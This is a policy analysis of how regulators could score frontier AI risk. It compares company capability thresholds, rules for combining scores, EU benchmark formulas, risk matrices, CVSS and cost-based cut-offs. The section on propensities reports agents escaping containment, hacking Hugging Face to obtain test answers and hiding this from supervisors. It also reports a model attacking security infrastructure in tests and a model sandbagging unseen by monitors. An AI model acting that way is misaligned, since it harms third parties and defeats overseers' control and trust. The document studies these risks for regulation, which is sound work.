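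In the Oxford memo, Caputo and colleagues want a common standard for tiers, so that regulators can compare developers and add up the risk from all of them. They prefer to define tiers by the likelihood and severity of harm, as nuclear and aviation regulators do. In their illustration, an 85 percent chance of a minor harm or a 1 percent chance of a serious one might be acceptable, while a 95 percent chance of the minor harm or a 5 percent chance of the serious one might be unacceptable.

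Where the numbers would be too uncertain, Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios. The full scenario marks the top tier, and partial versions mark lower ones. In the hospital example, an AI system that took down 200 hospitals would define the top tier, and one that got into a single poorly protected clinic might define a lower one. They would use tiers based on capabilities only if scenarios fail too. This order nearly reverses current practice, in which companies start with capabilities because those are simpler to test.

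They also propose safety buffers that grow with the measurement error and the danger of the tier. If a tier begins at 50 percent success on some test, and repeated tests of one model vary by 10 points either way, a regulator might place models in that tier once they score 40 percent. For a more dangerous tier, the buffer might be 15 or 20 points.

Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are the best candidate for numerical tiers. Organisations already report attacks, so there is a record to compare with, and they expect AI to exploit weak systems before well-protected ones, which would give some warning. This is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime but less convincing for the harms that matter most here. OpenAI deliberately tracks harms that nobody could have caused before, and a record of past attacks is least useful for estimating those. For such harms, the unreliable estimates that led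 Koessler and colleagues to prefer capability thresholds are still a problem.

### One model in three company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels for dangerous capabilities. The table shows how they treat cyberattacks and AI research in their current frameworks. For Google DeepMind, it gives the general definition from which the company derives its levels.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
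|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold in the policy's table | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | The minimal capabilities with which a model could cause severe harm through cyberattacks |
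| AI research | Could replace all the company's research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace because of automation | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Research ability that could, if badly managed, reduce society's ability to manage AI risks |

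These differences can change a model's classification. Suppose a generation of improvement took 20 weeks in 2024 and now takes 8, mainly because AI does much of the research. That is 2.5 times the old pace. It would cross Anthropic's threshold, which requires a doubling, as long as the trend also seemed likely to accelerate further. OpenAI's pace criterion for a Critical rating requires a fivefold increase, so OpenAI would probably rate the model High. A Critical rating would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

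In other cases OpenAI's wording is stricter. A superhuman research agent that cost ten times as much as the human staff would be Critical at OpenAI, whose definition has no limit on cost. At Anthropic it would be too expensive to count as a replacement, so it would cross the threshold only if the overall pace of progress doubled. Anthropic has also confirmed that its threshold would not be crossed if AI made researchers far more productive but a chip shortage kept the overall pace the same. OpenAI could still rate that model High, because that level depends on how much the model helps a researcher, not on the pace of the field.

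Google DeepMind's definitions depend on consequences, so two assessors would first have to agree on what reduces "society's overall ability to manage AI risks". For cyberattacks, the company has to allow for outsiders who put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers did. But it does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may judge the level for AI research partly by whether its own research has sped up.

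OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and on 1 September OpenAI concluded that it had. Under the table in Anthropic's policy, the same model would cross no cyber threshold. It might still come under Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but that depends on the model, how heavily people rely on it and what it can reach. Anthropic deals with some legal requirements in separate documents, so the table may not contain all its rules on cyberattacks.

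Even with a fairly detailed anchor, OpenAI had to use judgement. The anchor refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Apart from the two test sets, the detailed evidence in OpenAI's announcement covered one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, where Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. The announcement also described the model as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a little weaker than the framework's "without human intervention". OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, which may well be right. But a developer that wanted to avoid the Critical level could have argued from the same wording that two systems are not "many".

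### Whether to score what a model tends to do

All the levels in the table concern what a model can do, or what its abilities lead to, but many of the worst possibilities also depend on what it does unprompted. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, and tried to hide it. A capability score could have shown that the agents were able to do this, but not whether they would do it unprompted.

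Propensities are worth scoring because they can rank models differently than capabilities do. After the incident, OpenAI built a test from very hard hacking tasks that gave models tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, took them in 56 percent of the runs. Astra never did, according to OpenAI. Astra is more dangerous by capability, but Sol might be the greater risk for an owner who leaves the model running unattended overnight.

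The case against is that such results depend heavily on the situation. OpenAI ran the test in a simulation with the usual cyber safeguards off, and warned that the figures do not describe normal use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that in a different simulation, with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra still received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A score based on the hacking test would therefore be zero, while one based on the coding tasks would be higher, and neither is obviously the model's true propensity.

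Rare behaviour is hard to observe. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions once in 1,000 tasks. In a test of 100 tasks, there is about a 90 percent chance that testers see nothing (0.999¹⁰⁰). If customers give it a million tasks a day, it oversteps about 1,000 times a day. Capabilities are easier to observe, partly because testers can ask for them directly. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This doesn't establish how often it would underperform unasked. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it.

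The three companies take a similar approach, in which capabilities trigger the extra precautions and evidence about propensities is considered afterwards. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on whether a system could carry out sabotage if directed to, and a developer can then offer evidence that the system lacks the propensity. Google DeepMind has a lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness (roughly, how well a model understands its own circumstances), and can accept a model that reaches this level if the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. OpenAI describes sandbagging and undermining safeguards as involving both "ability and propensity", but keeps them among its research categories. OpenAI may go further, since its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revised framework and said the company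 now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

This arrangement sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it relies on propensity evidence where that evidence is weakest. Seeing a model attack a third party is strong evidence that it sometimes will, but not seeing an attack is only weak evidence that it won't. A regulator could therefore raise a score on the basis of observed misbehaviour alone, but lower it for good behaviour only after many realistic trials.

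## Combining several scores into one result

A regulator that has chosen its properties and levels still has to choose a rule for combining the scores. The choice matters because two reasonable rules can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

### What each rule assumes

Suppose a regulator scores systems from 1 to 10 on four properties: help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks, manipulation and autonomy. A specialised biology model scores 10 on biological weapons and 2 on each of the others, and a general assistant scores 5 on all four.

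| Rule | Biology model | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 16 | 20 |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Number of properties at 6 or above | 1 | 0 |
| Highest single score | 10 | 5 |

A regulator that adds scores, as Canada does with its questionnaire, assumes that less of one property makes up for more of another at a fixed rate, set by the weights. The arithmetic mean rests on the same assumption, since it is the sum divided by the number of properties.

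The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. Raising one score from 2 to 4 increases the result by the same proportion as raising it from 5 to 10. The geometric mean suits a harm that requires all the scored properties at once. In the attack on 200 hospitals, a system that can't break into a network is of little use, however long it can work unattended. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals (1 divided by each score), and it depends even more on the lowest scores than the geometric mean does.

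Counting the properties that score above a threshold treats them as equally important and ignores how far above it they score, so a 6 can count as much as a 10. Using the highest score assumes that one severe danger is enough to require testing and audit. It also assumes that the scales are comparable, so that a 7 for cyberattacks is about as bad as a 7 for manipulation.

### How an average can hide a danger

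The biology model is probably the one to worry about, yet the sum and all three means rank it below the assistant. If the regulator gave the biological weapons score more than 1.8 times the weight of each of the others, the biology model would have the higher sum, but a cyberattack specialist with one 10 and three 2s would still rank below the assistant. A more thorough rubric can make the problem worse. If the regulator added four more properties and the biology model scored 2 on each, its mean would fall from 4 to 3, although the model would be no safer.

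The highest-score rule avoids this. OpenAI's framework works similarly, since Astra's cyber skills alone were enough to trigger the precautions for a Critical model. The drawback is that, at the same cut-off, the rule flags every system the mean would flag and usually more, because a system's highest score is never below its mean.

Some of the extra systems will be harmless. Suppose a rubric has ten properties, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly putting a harmless system over the cut-off. If the errors are independent, about 40 percent of harmless systems will be over at least one cut-off (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To reduce that to 5 percent, the regulator would need an error rate of about 0.5 percent on each test. It could do this by raising the cut-offs, but then it would miss more dangerous systems.

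Using the highest score also ignores how properties combine. A system with a 7 for intrusion and a 7 for autonomy gets the same result as one with a 7 and a 1. One compromise is to score each path to harm separately. The regulator gives each path the lowest score among the properties it requires, then uses the highest result across all the paths. A system with a 9 for intrusion and a 2 for autonomy would get a 2 for the hospital attack. That is too low if the attackers can supply what the system lacks. For example, a skilled gang could keep the system on task, and the 9 would then be a better guide.

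Averaging makes more sense when several tests imperfectly measure the same property, because it cancels some of their errors. Taking the highest score would favor results that are too high by chance.

### A benchmark formula for the EU

The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, treat this as one underlying ability that several benchmarks, or standard tests, all partly measure. They wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, as outside experts whose advice does not bind the Commission. Their worked example uses four benchmarks:

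| Benchmark | What it contains | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest part of a set of mathematics problems | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

The formula multiplies each result, written as a fraction of 1, by its weight. It then adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25.

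The cut-off in the example is 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, though a regulator could choose another reference model. Suppose a model gets 0.75, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90 on the four tests. Its score is 1.95 + 1.80 + 1.38 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.66, so it qualifies. If its GPQA result were 0.30 instead of 0.55, its score would be 0.84 and it would not qualify. But because the score is a weighted sum, a higher result on another test could make up the difference. Raising the mathematics result from 0.60 to 0.67 would bring the score to 1.00, just over the cut-off.

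The weights come from a statistical method called principal component analysis. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the four tests on 33 models. The method treats each model as a point with four coordinates, one for each test score. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The method finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's combined score is its position along that line.

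Before looking for the line, they put the tests on a common scale by subtracting the average result on each test and dividing by the spread of results. The −5.25 comes from this step, which gives a model with average results a score of zero. The scaling also explains most of the differences between the weights, since the four tests contribute almost equally on the common scale, between 23 and 26 percent each. GPQA gets the largest weight in the formula mainly because the models' results on it were closest together, so each point there separates them more.

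The weights therefore describe how models differ from one another. A regulator who wants to score danger should instead weight each skill by how much harm it could do. The line also captures only 69 percent of the variation among the models. The score leaves out most of the rest, such as when a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which the regulator puts every test score on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, either equally or with weights it chooses. They think this would lose very little accuracy, but the difference can matter near the cut-off. The model with the weak GPQA result is clearly below GPT-4o on the full formula (0.84 against 0.99), but the two are almost tied on a plain average (0.6375 against 0.638).

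### Testing in stages

To save money, the study proposes running the tests in three steps, with illustrative cut-offs:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model below 65 percent is out.
2. The developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The cut-offs are 40 and 45 percent.
3. The developer runs everything else and works out the combined score.

The third step would include two more expensive tests that the formula leaves out, on fixing real software bugs and on machine-learning engineering.

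These steps save money, but they also change the aggregation rule. The formula lets a good result in mathematics make up for a bad one in science, but it isn't used to score a model that fails an early step. The model with 0.30 on GPQA and 0.67 on mathematics would pass on its total of 1.00, yet the second step would exclude it. The wording of that step is slightly unclear about whether a model has to fail both tests to be excluded, but the study's summary suggests that failing one is enough. If so, a developer that wanted to avoid the duties would only need a poor result on one test.

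### How stable the formula is

Hobbhahn and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking of the 33 models changed when they altered the data. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Adding random errors of about 5 percentage points to every result gave a tau of 0.91, meaning about 23 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places. Removing any one of the tests gave 0.91 to 0.93, and removing two gave 0.80 to 0.88. Removing 20 of the models at random gave an average of 0.98. They concluded that the method was robust enough for practical purposes, but called the analysis preliminary.

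This is good evidence that the overall order is stable, but a legal duty depends on the order around the cut-off. Nine of the 33 models reached the cut-off of 0.99, and the tenth, Mistral Large, scored 0.94. Errors of only 2.5 percentage points on each test would typically move a score by about 0.13, more than twice that gap. Even rounding the weights can change which models reach the cut-off. With the weights as printed, GPT-4o scores 0.98 and misses the cut-off, which was based on its own score.

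Bad data can do more damage than random error. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st, with a score of −2.66, because it repeatedly reached its output limit before answering. DeepSeek built it from V3, which came fifth. The table also lists Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, at 73 percent on the hardest mathematics problems and 8 percent on MMLU-Pro, which looks like another error. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the problem with DeepSeek-R1, warn that there may be others, and present the table only as an illustration. A regulator would have to clean up such results before using them to calculate weights.

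This basket of tests is now dated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought that HumanEval might be saturated and MMLU-Pro nearly so. By July of that year, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Perfect results on all four tests would give a combined score of only 4.90, and o3-mini, from January 2025, already had 3.11. They recommended revising the tests and the cut-off every six months, which a regulator could do without changing the method.

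A new basket of tests would not fix some of the study's other limits. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully established what the combined score means, and that it depends on which models and tests are included. They also leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying models as posing systemic risk. None of the four tests measures a dangerous skill directly.

### Fifteen models in four domains

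*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a companion study for the same research centre, compares several aggregation rules for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. The researchers scored 15 real models in four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, abstraction and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model's score in a domain is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time.

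The choice of mean made little difference. For 12 of the 15 models, the arithmetic and harmonic means were within 0.06 of each other, and for the other three the gap was 0.13 or 0.14. The cut-off mattered much more. With any of the three means, eight models scored at least 3.5, four reached 4.0 and only o1 reached 4.5. Burden and colleagues describe 4.0 as roughly the level at which models such as GPT-4o qualify, but GPT-4o's arithmetic mean in their table is 3.90.

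The number of domains a model had to pass also changed the outcome, particularly for models near the threshold. Requiring a pass in every domain excluded models that were weak in only one. Burden and colleagues suggest that passing three out of four might be enough, because even the best models have occasional weaknesses.

The choice of mean can still matter to a regulator scoring danger. The study measures generality, and a narrow biology model could be very dangerous without being general. The means agreed because most of the 15 models were about equally good in every domain. For the lopsided biology model in the earlier example, the means range from 2.5 to 4.0.

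Burden and colleagues recommend the geometric or harmonic mean to anyone who wants to be careful about calling a model general-purpose, since a low score in one domain pulls the result down. In a rubric for danger, these means are the less careful choice, because low scores in other domains would help a model that is dangerous in one domain avoid mandatory testing and audit.

### Two triggers instead of one

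Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a capability score misses models that are below the frontier in general ability but still have dangerous tendencies. His proposal adds a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour, such as whether a model will help with a cyberattack. To limit the cost, he would test in two tiers:

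- Every general-purpose model takes cheap capability tests, along with some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control.
- A model goes on to the expensive safety tests, including those for cyberattacks and weapons, if it passes a minimum level of capability. It also goes on if it raises a red flag in the quick tests, or if somebody plans to use it in a high-risk area such as medical diagnosis.

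Vanschoren would classify models on a "combination" of the two kinds of evidence, which leaves open how to combine them. If a model had to meet both triggers, the proposal would miss the models that motivate it, so his argument seems to require that either one is enough. Even then, a model of modest general ability that knows a lot about pathogens might show no warning signs of manipulation or loss of control, and then nobody would give it the biology test. A regulator could catch more of these models by setting the minimum for the first tier well below the high-impact level.

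The safety tests are also immature. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but notes that many cover very specific problems and that tests written by AI models can be unreliable. He considers the tests for manipulation and loss of control to be early, and those for cyberattacks fairly mature. He would still have human experts red-team the models.

### Why multiplying levels misleads

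All of these calculations treat the scores as measured quantities, but the levels in most rubrics are ordinal. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but nobody has established by how much. Arithmetic on such levels can therefore give results that depend only on how someone numbered them.

The best-known way to combine scores is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Many organisations number both from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. The table below compares two risks, first with the levels numbered 1 to 5 and then with the same levels renumbered 1, 2, 4, 7 and 20.

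| Risk | Likelihood level | Severity level | Product, usual labels | Product, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | Second | Fifth | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 20 = 40 |
| Frequent accident | Fourth | Third | 4 × 3 = 12 | 7 × 4 = 28 |

The order reverses, although neither risk has changed and both sets of labels rank the levels the same way. Adding has the same problem, since the usual labels give both risks a total of 7, while the new ones give 22 and 11. The highest-score rule gives the same ranking under both sets of labels, and so does counting how many levels pass a threshold. This is a good reason to prefer those two rules when a rubric has only rough levels.

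*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with these matrices. One example, taken from earlier critics, compares a leak that spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour with one that spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both count as frequent, but the first gets a medium rating because its severity is negligible, while the second gets a high rating. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Krisper also warns that a matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random when one factor tends to fall as another rises, as likelihood and severity often do.

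The oil industry has a similar problem. A review published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, covering 30 papers that recommended risk matrices, found that rankings could reverse depending on whether high or low numbers stood for the worst outcomes, and that there was no standard for choosing which to use.

People who use these methods reply that the methods are simpler, more transparent and need less data, so officials are more likely to use them in a crisis. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* rejects this argument because such rankings can put risks in the wrong order and conceal that one risk is many times larger than another. Others have tried to improve the matrix. The Winton Centre at Cambridge designed one whose cells grow as the risk increases, and the UK used that shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. In a study, people using it correctly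 answered 11 of 18 questions about comparing risks.

Krisper would replace matrices with estimated ranges for probabilities and losses. That works for fuel leaks, but estimates for unprecedented AI-assisted attacks are still unreliable.

### The formula for software flaws

People in computer security have long disputed this kind of arithmetic. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that version 3 was still the most widely used in 2025. A scorer chooses levels for eight features of a flaw, and a formula turns those levels into numbers.

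*Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) writes the formula out. Four of the features concern how easily an attacker can use the flaw, and the formula multiplies them:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges needed × user involvement

An attack over the internet counts as 0.85 and one that needs physical access as 0.20. Damage is measured by the loss of secrecy (C), accuracy (I) and availability (A). Each loss counts as 0, 0.22 or 0.56, and the formula combines them as 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A). The worst flaw that stays within one system gets 3.89 for ease of attack and 5.87 for damage, which add up to 9.8 after rounding up, or "critical". If the same flaw requires physical access, the score drops to 6.8, or "medium". When a flaw lets an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable component, the damage formula changes and includes a term raised to the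 15th power.

Critics asked where these numbers came from. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) explains that the maintainers first sorted a set of real flaws into severity levels by judgement. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced the sorting, but the mathematicians could not match it exactly.

Mell and colleagues, several of whom maintain CVSS, agree that arithmetic on ordinal levels is invalid in most cases. They defend the CVSS equation as a black box that is acceptable if used only to rank flaws. To test it, they had 12 experts compare 66 types of flaw, which cover 90 percent of the flaws in the main US database. The equation's scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by at most 0.40, from the nearest set of scores that fitted the experts' combined opinion. All but one type fell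 in the right severity band.

That is a fairly strong reply about ranking, but the experts were members of the group that maintains CVSS. The test shows that the equation reproduces their opinions, which could be wrong. Mell and colleagues also note that nobody has formally checked the equation on the other 2,430 combinations of levels.

The defence would partly carry over to a legal threshold. A threshold depends only on the order of the systems, because every system above some point in the ranking must be tested and audited. But the order has to be right near that point, and the one flaw in the wrong band scored 6.8 instead of 7.2, with the line at 7.0. The regulator also couldn't use the scores for anything that depends on the distance between them, such as a fine proportional to the score.

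Another complaint is that people use CVSS for the wrong purpose. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University think too many organisations treat the basic score as the risk a flaw poses to them. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". FIRST, the organisation that owns CVSS, tells users in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) to add information about current threats and their own computers. An AI rubric that scored only a model's capabilities would need similar additions.

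Version 4 of CVSS replaced the equation with a lookup table. According to FIRST, the maintainers sorted about 15 million possible combinations into 270 groups, and experts compared the groups. The method that ranks chess players from their matches then turned these comparisons into a single ranking. Five members marked where they thought each severity band should begin, and the maintainers used the average. A final adjustment changes the score slightly to reflect differences within a group. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) applies this version to "skills", add-ons for AI agents.

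An AI regulator could do something similar. Five properties with three levels each give 243 combinations, slightly fewer than the 270 groups. Experts could rank the combinations without assigning points to each level, and could place one with a single extreme danger near the top even if its other properties were mild. They would still have to agree on the order, and a single ranking can hide how much they disagreed.

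## Deriving the cut-off from risks and costs

A rubric produces a score, but the regulator still has to decide which scores make testing and audit mandatory. Any threshold will produce some false positives and some false negatives, but the regulator can compare their consequences.

### The cost of the two errors

Suppose a full red-teaming exercise costs €5 million and a dangerous system would do €10 billion of damage. Testing a harmless system wastes €5 million. Leaving a dangerous one untested costs whatever part of the €10 billion the test would have prevented. Since the regulator doesn't know which kind of system it has, it has to weigh the loss by its probability. Testing is worth requiring when:

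Probability of danger × loss × share of dangers the test would catch and avert > cost of the test

The cut-off probability is the cost of the test divided by the product of the damage and the share of dangers the test catches. With a perfect test, it is €5 million ÷ €10 billion, or 0.05 percent. If the test catches only half of the dangers, it prevents half as much damage, so the cut-off doubles to 0.1 percent and the test is worth requiring for fewer systems.

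The share of dangers averted depends on both the test and what happens after it. If red-teamers find 80 percent of dangers but the developer fixes only 60 percent of those, the exercise averts 48 percent.

At a cut-off of 0.05 percent, one system in 2,000 is dangerous, so developers would test 1,999 harmless systems for each dangerous one. This testing breaks even only because the loss from a dangerous system is 2,000 times the cost of a test.

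To apply the cut-off to a rubric, the regulator needs to know what share of systems at each score is dangerous, which nobody has measured for AI systems. Suppose the share is 1 in 10,000 among systems that score 2 and 1 in 500 among systems that score 3. For the test that catches half of dangerous systems, the cut-off is 1 in 1,000, which falls between these shares, so the duty should begin at a score of 3.

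### Why a ban needs a higher cut-off

A ban costs much more than a test because, if the system is harmless, the public loses all its benefits. If those benefits are worth €500 million and a ban would prevent all the harm from a dangerous system, a ban is worthwhile only if the probability that the system is dangerous is above 5 percent.

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Cut-off probability |
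|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | €5 million | 100% | 0.05% |
| Test that catches half | €5 million | 50% | 0.1% |
| Ban | €500 million | 100% | 5% |

A test result can also justify a ban later. Suppose a system has a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous, and the test catches half of dangerous systems but wrongly flags one in 200 harmless ones. If the test flags this system, the probability that it is dangerous rises to about 17 percent, well above the cut-off for a ban.

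If the regulator bans every flagged system, those false alarms will make it ban one harmless system in 200, at an average cost of €2.5 million per harmless system tested. Adding that to the cost of the test raises the cut-off for testing from 0.1 to about 0.15 percent. This is still far below the cut-off for a ban, so a law can sensibly require tests for systems that it would be wrong to prohibit.

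### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

The formula needs a probability, and a regulator looking at a new model seldom has one. Koessler and colleagues suggest estimating the risk in advance for a level of capability, and using the result to decide where the capability threshold should be. Their method has three steps:

1. Set a risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to the harm and includes other factors, such as how many people would attempt an attack.
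3. Find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. That becomes the capability threshold, and it triggers safety measures that should bring the risk back down.

Suppose the regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of the attack on 200 hospitals by more than 0.1 percentage points, and estimates that five groups would try each year. A model at level 1 for intrusion adds 0.01 percentage points to each group's chance of success, and a model at level 2 adds 0.05. The yearly increases are then about 0.05 and 0.25 points, so the capability threshold should be level 2. If 12 groups would try, level 1 would add about 0.12 points and the threshold would have to move down. The right threshold therefore depends partly on facts unrelated to the model, such as how many groups would attempt an attack.

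Other industries use risk thresholds both directly and indirectly. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours, and engineers can compare a design directly with that limit. American nuclear regulators use safety goals indirectly, to judge whether plants in general need a new requirement. Koessler and colleagues want AI regulators to use risk thresholds mainly in the indirect way.

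Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such thresholds must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This is stricter than the formula, which would let an operator stop once a precaution cost slightly more than the harm it prevented.

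Regulators can also set stricter limits for large accidents than the formula gives. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts an accident that kills 10 people if its yearly probability is at most 1 in 100,000. For 100 deaths the limit is 1 in 10 million, and for 1,000 it is 1 in a billion. An accident ten times as bad has to be 100 times as rare, whereas under the formula it would only have to be ten times as rare. If an AI regulator followed the Dutch rule, a rise in the possible loss from €10 billion to €100 billion would cut the threshold for the half-effective test from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent, rather than to 0.01 percent.

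A risk threshold also has to specify which harms count and over what period. A limit for one path to harm should be lower than a limit for all of them together. US regulators once applied separate limits of 30 in a million to three dangers from rocket launches, but later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Koessler and colleagues note that a period of 12 months would fit a company's business cycle but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

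Where criminals already do harm without AI, the threshold should usually limit the increase that a model causes. As with anchors, the increase needs a fixed baseline, or successive small increases from rival companies could add up to a large one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use inconsistent baselines, including comparisons with human performance.

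### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Koessler and colleagues have serious doubts about their own method. AI has caused few recorded disasters, so estimates depend on risk models and expert judgement. Rare, very large harms are difficult to estimate in any industry, and there may be dangers no one has thought of. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers, so the evidence is split between them. A company that must stay below a risk threshold also has a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, they suggest splitting a danger into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the effect on obtaining a pathogen and another the effect on releasing it.

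They still see advantages in writing a risk threshold down. A regulator can express the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, and so avoid being strict about one and lax about the other. A company that has stated in advance how much risk is acceptable will also find it harder to decide later that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable. And people setting a risk threshold must consider likelihood, which Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly ignored when setting capability thresholds. A capability that could cause a disaster might be very unlikely to do so, in which case the capability threshold would be stricter than necessary.

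Since then, several groups have tried to produce the missing numbers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start with the harm attackers would do without AI, then ask experts how much a model with a given benchmark score would change it. For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. A simulation repeats this calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, producing a range for the yearly loss.

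*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the companion study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine security experts made estimates for one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts produced estimates for all nine. In seven, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss.

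The simulated and human experts agreed fairly well on probabilities. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' figures were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and the estimated increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human experts also disagreed with each other most about quantities, and their disagreement grew for models that could solve harder tasks, which are the models a regulator most needs to classify. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower.

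In the other two scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed the chance of very large losses and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and offer them mainly so that experts can see where they disagree.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum threshold for all companies, based on expected harm. It assumes that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so a regulator that relied on the reported figure could set its cut-off about 30 times too high. Anterola and colleagues chose the other numbers in their cyber model themselves, for illustration. They found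 the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

In their model, the harm also depends on how a company releases its system. It is lower when only vetted customers have access than when the general public does. It can be higher when the company publishes the weights, since people can then copy the system and remove its safeguards. A capability threshold based on risk might therefore have to be lower for a system with public weights than for one that only vetted customers can use.

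An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still be good enough to decide whether a system must be tested. Suppose a restaurant chatbot has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a €10 billion loss, and a model that can break into hospitals has a 2 percent chance. With a cut-off of 0.1 percent, an error of that size would not change which of the two must be tested. It could change the result for systems close to the cut-off, where the regulator would have to rely on a safety margin or further tests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the phrases currently used instead of numerical cut-offs, such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identify the danger but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

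### A line that moves with the best models

A regulator can compare models with one another instead of estimating harm. The EU, for example, defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a relative cut-off, with audits for models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests.

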